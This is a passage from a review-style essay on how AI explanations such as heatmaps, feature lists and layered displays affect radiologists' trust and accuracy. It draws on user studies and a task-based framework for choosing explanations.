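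The evidence that the explanations were useful is weaker than it looks. Baskerville and colleagues compared the usefulness ratings with 1, the lowest score on the scale, so the test could show only that participants rated the explanations above the minimum. The results for willingness to adopt the system are more convincing, because the medians were between 4 and 5 and 3 meant no change from a system without explanations. But all ten participants were co-authors of the paper, and each saw only one example at each depth, always starting with the heatmap. A radiologist prepared the explanations by hand, so the study tests the explanation formats, not whether any real system's explanations are faithful.

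### More detail can lower trust

In the lung nodule experiment by Ewals and colleagues, readers received system-level information before they started and, in half of the cases, additional case-level information during the task. All 20 first completed a tutorial on three CT scans, which included obvious cancers, false flags and nodules the AI had missed. Their average score on an 11-question test about what the system could and couldn't do rose from 5.7 to 8.6. Using the system on seven more scans did not raise the score significantly further, so a hospital can't assume that radiologists will learn a system's limits just by using it.

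The additional case-level information was a list of nodule features, which lowered readers' trust but had no significant effect on how often they changed their assessments. Two expert radiologists, not the AI, had written the list, and the participants did not know this. Some readers noticed inconsistencies, which may have arisen because the list had no connection with how the AI calculated its predictions. If so, they were right to suspect the explanation, whatever the quality of the predictions.

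*Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) found much stronger distrust. The researchers trained a network to distinguish MRI images of healthy muscles from those affected by distal myopathies, a group of inherited muscle diseases. It was about 95% accurate, with an AUC of 0.997, on images from patients who were not in the training data. Seven radiologists, most of them residents or clinical researchers, then judged five of its heatmaps.

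The seven radiologists' comments included "very broad and generic", and none of them agreed that the heatmaps avoided irrelevant areas. On average, about 30% of the heat lay inside the areas a senior radiologist had marked, ranging from 6% on the worst map to 80% on the best. Five radiologists said they distrusted the model, and the other two said they tended to.

The radiologists had good reason to distrust the heatmaps. Blurring the most highlighted parts of the muscle images first changed the model's output hardly more on average than blurring the least highlighted parts first. The model was accurate in testing, so poor heatmaps could lead a radiologist to reject good advice. No comparison group judged the model without heatmaps, so the radiologists might have distrusted it anyway.

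Explanations don't have a consistent effect on trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed ten studies. Five found that explanations increased clinicians' trust, three found no clear effect, and in two the result depended on the explanation. They also point out that more trust is not a benefit in itself. More trust would probably have helped in the myopathy study. In Wagner and Schlippe's experiment, half of the diagnoses were incorrect, and participants needed to be more suspicious of those.

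### What different tasks call for

In the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, Savage, Sulam and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for choosing explanations. Under their framework, an explanation must be technically robust, suit its user and match the clinical task. The framework also divides the work between developers, vendors and hospitals. For example, hospitals must check that the explanations still work locally.

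Robustness comes first, because a good layout can't fix an explanation that misrepresents the model. Savage and colleagues point to a sham AI for detecting aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). It found almost none, yet radiologists performed no worse with its heatmaps than with those from a highly accurate model. The radiologists may have ignored the sham AI's heatmaps, but the accurate model's heatmaps evidently gave them little advantage.

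The framework then matches explanations to tasks. A box or outline suits searching for a lesion or planning a biopsy. A measurement suits a decision that depends on a threshold, such as one for the width of the aorta. Examples or counterfactuals suit judgements that depend on the whole image, such as estimating a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, where there is no single abnormality to mark. The table applies this approach to four common tasks and adds requests from the surveys and interviews.

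| Task | What the reader must decide | Most useful at first glance | Useful on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worklist triage | Whether to open this exam now | Suspected condition and urgency | Location, where regulation allows it |
| Detection | Whether anything abnormal is there | Box or outline, with confidence | Common false flags for this finding |
| Benign or malignant | How suspicious the lesion is | Main features in standard terms, with a calibrated probability | Similar cases with confirmed diagnoses |
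| Staging | How far the cancer has spread | Marked lesions and their measurements | The rule that leads from them to the stage |

For an urgent finding such as a pneumothorax, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong recommend immediately showing the finding, its location, its urgency and the system's uncertainty. US rules don't allow triage software to mark a location. A short message is still enough for the first decision, since the radiologist will examine the scan herself once she opens it.

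Radiologists need more than a correctly placed box to decide whether a lesion is malignant, because the box does not describe the lesion's margin or calcification. Staging may need several kinds of explanation at once. Savage and colleagues suggest marking the main tumour, lymph nodes and possible bone metastases, adding measurements, and describing features such as invasion of the pleura.

### Experience and time

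Experience is a less reliable guide to how much detail a reader needs. In Ketabi and colleagues' survey, senior radiologists selected a wider range of explanations than residents did. But Baskerville and colleagues found no relationship between experience and preferred depth. In the lung nodule study, none of the readers' recorded characteristics predicted their understanding of the AI or their trust in it. Both experiments were too small to rule out moderate differences.

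The interviewed radiologists thought that less experienced doctors accepted AI output more readily. If so, giving those doctors long written reasons may make matters worse, since the less expert readers in the Seoul experiment were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. It makes more sense to give readers explanations they can check. A doctor in an emergency department may be able to see that a box lies on a nipple shadow but not whether a nodule's margin is spiculated, so an explanation that cites the margin gives her another claim to take on trust.

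Time limits what even an expert can check. The radiologists in the Thai interviews read about 31 chest X-rays a day. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong cite a usability test of another chest X-ray product in which AI increased reporting time by 14 seconds, or 33%, mostly because readers examined the heatmaps. The increase could have been due to chance, but if it were real, it would add about seven minutes to a day of 31 X-rays. Fourteen seconds would matter much less in staging a cancer on a whole-body scan, which takes far longer than reading one X-ray.

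One AI expert pointed out that an extra click on each case becomes 100 clicks for a doctor who performs the task 100 times. An explanation that is reasonable for one difficult nodule can therefore be intolerable when the software shows it for every minor finding on a long list.

### A short default with more on request

One answer is to show a little information at first and let the radiologist open the rest. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong call this progressive disclosure. The radiologists in the PET-CT study similarly wanted to adjust the amount of detail to the difficulty of the case. On the invented X-ray, the first screen could show the box, the words "possible nodule" and a calibrated probability. One click could open the nodule's features and similar cases. Error rates and information about the training data could be on a third screen, since they are the same for every patient.

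Showing the explanation only on request would keep the X-ray visible and save the detail for cases where it is needed. The main difficulty is that readers look for more information when they are in doubt, and a convincing false flag doesn't create doubt, so they may never open the explanation that would have revealed the error. Displaying everything from the start doesn't fully solve this, because readers can ignore text as easily as a button.

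Software could open the additional information automatically when the score is close to the threshold or the image comes from an unfamiliar scanner. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong propose labels such as "verification required" for borderline results, but they would limit prompts to ambiguous or important findings so that readers don't get too many. These triggers would still miss errors that the system makes with high confidence on ordinary images.

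Disagreement between the system and the radiologist is probably a better trigger for showing an explanation. If she has recorded "end of the first rib" and the system then reports a nodule, the software could prompt her to look at that area again and show the features behind its score. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong recommend a neutral prompt, because a persuasive one could lead her to abandon a correct opinion. This approach works only if she records her opinion first, and it can't catch an error that she and the system both make.

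Some information is too important to put behind a click. If a product often mistakes rib ends for nodules, a five-word warning next to a box on the first rib would be more useful than a full account of the training data on another screen. A layered display seems sensible but is untested in this research, since neither the interviews nor the PET-CT study compared one with a fixed display.

Savage and colleagues discuss explanations that adapt to each user. Software could learn from a radiologist's feedback how long or complex she likes explanations to be, or how early she likes to see them. They consider this adaptation unnecessary for simple tasks, such as detecting free air in the abdomen, where a box or outline may be enough.

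Readers tend to rate a fluent reason highly even when it supports a wrong diagnosis, so a system that learns from those ratings could get better at producing persuasive explanations for its false flags. Savage and colleagues ask hospitals to recheck reliability as the explanations change. A more cautious design would let feedback alter the layout and length of explanations but not the medical reasons, at least until later scans or biopsies had shown which flags were right.

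### Why preference is weak evidence of benefit

A radiologist can judge whether an explanation is clear, but she usually can't tell from her own experience whether it makes her more accurate. She rarely learns the outcome immediately, and an explanation that helped her accept a wrong flag will have felt as helpful as one that supported a right flag. Participants in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues liked text best even though it made them more likely to accept misleading advice. In the chemotherapy experiment that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, explanations made clinicians more willing to accept recommendations without helping them identify the incorrect ones. An explanation can also get lower ratings for exposing an error, as the plot did in the PET-CT study.

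An explanation cannot help radiologists who don't open it. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that some clinicians skipped explanations that delayed a decision or seemed repetitive, complicated or irrelevant, while others looked at an explanation only to confirm what they already believed. Suppose one explanation would expose 60% of false flags if radiologists always opened it, but they open it for only 5% of false flags. It would then expose 3%. A simpler explanation that would expose 20% if they always opened it, but that they open for 80% of false flags, would expose 16%. Even if radiologists recognised every exposed error, the more informative explanation would prevent fewer mistakes.

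Radiologists' stated preferences are useful evidence about whether they will use an explanation, especially if they have worked with the software for years. Records of which explanations they open are better evidence. Developers could use both to discard formats that radiologists won't tolerate, then test the remaining ones on true and false flags with known outcomes.
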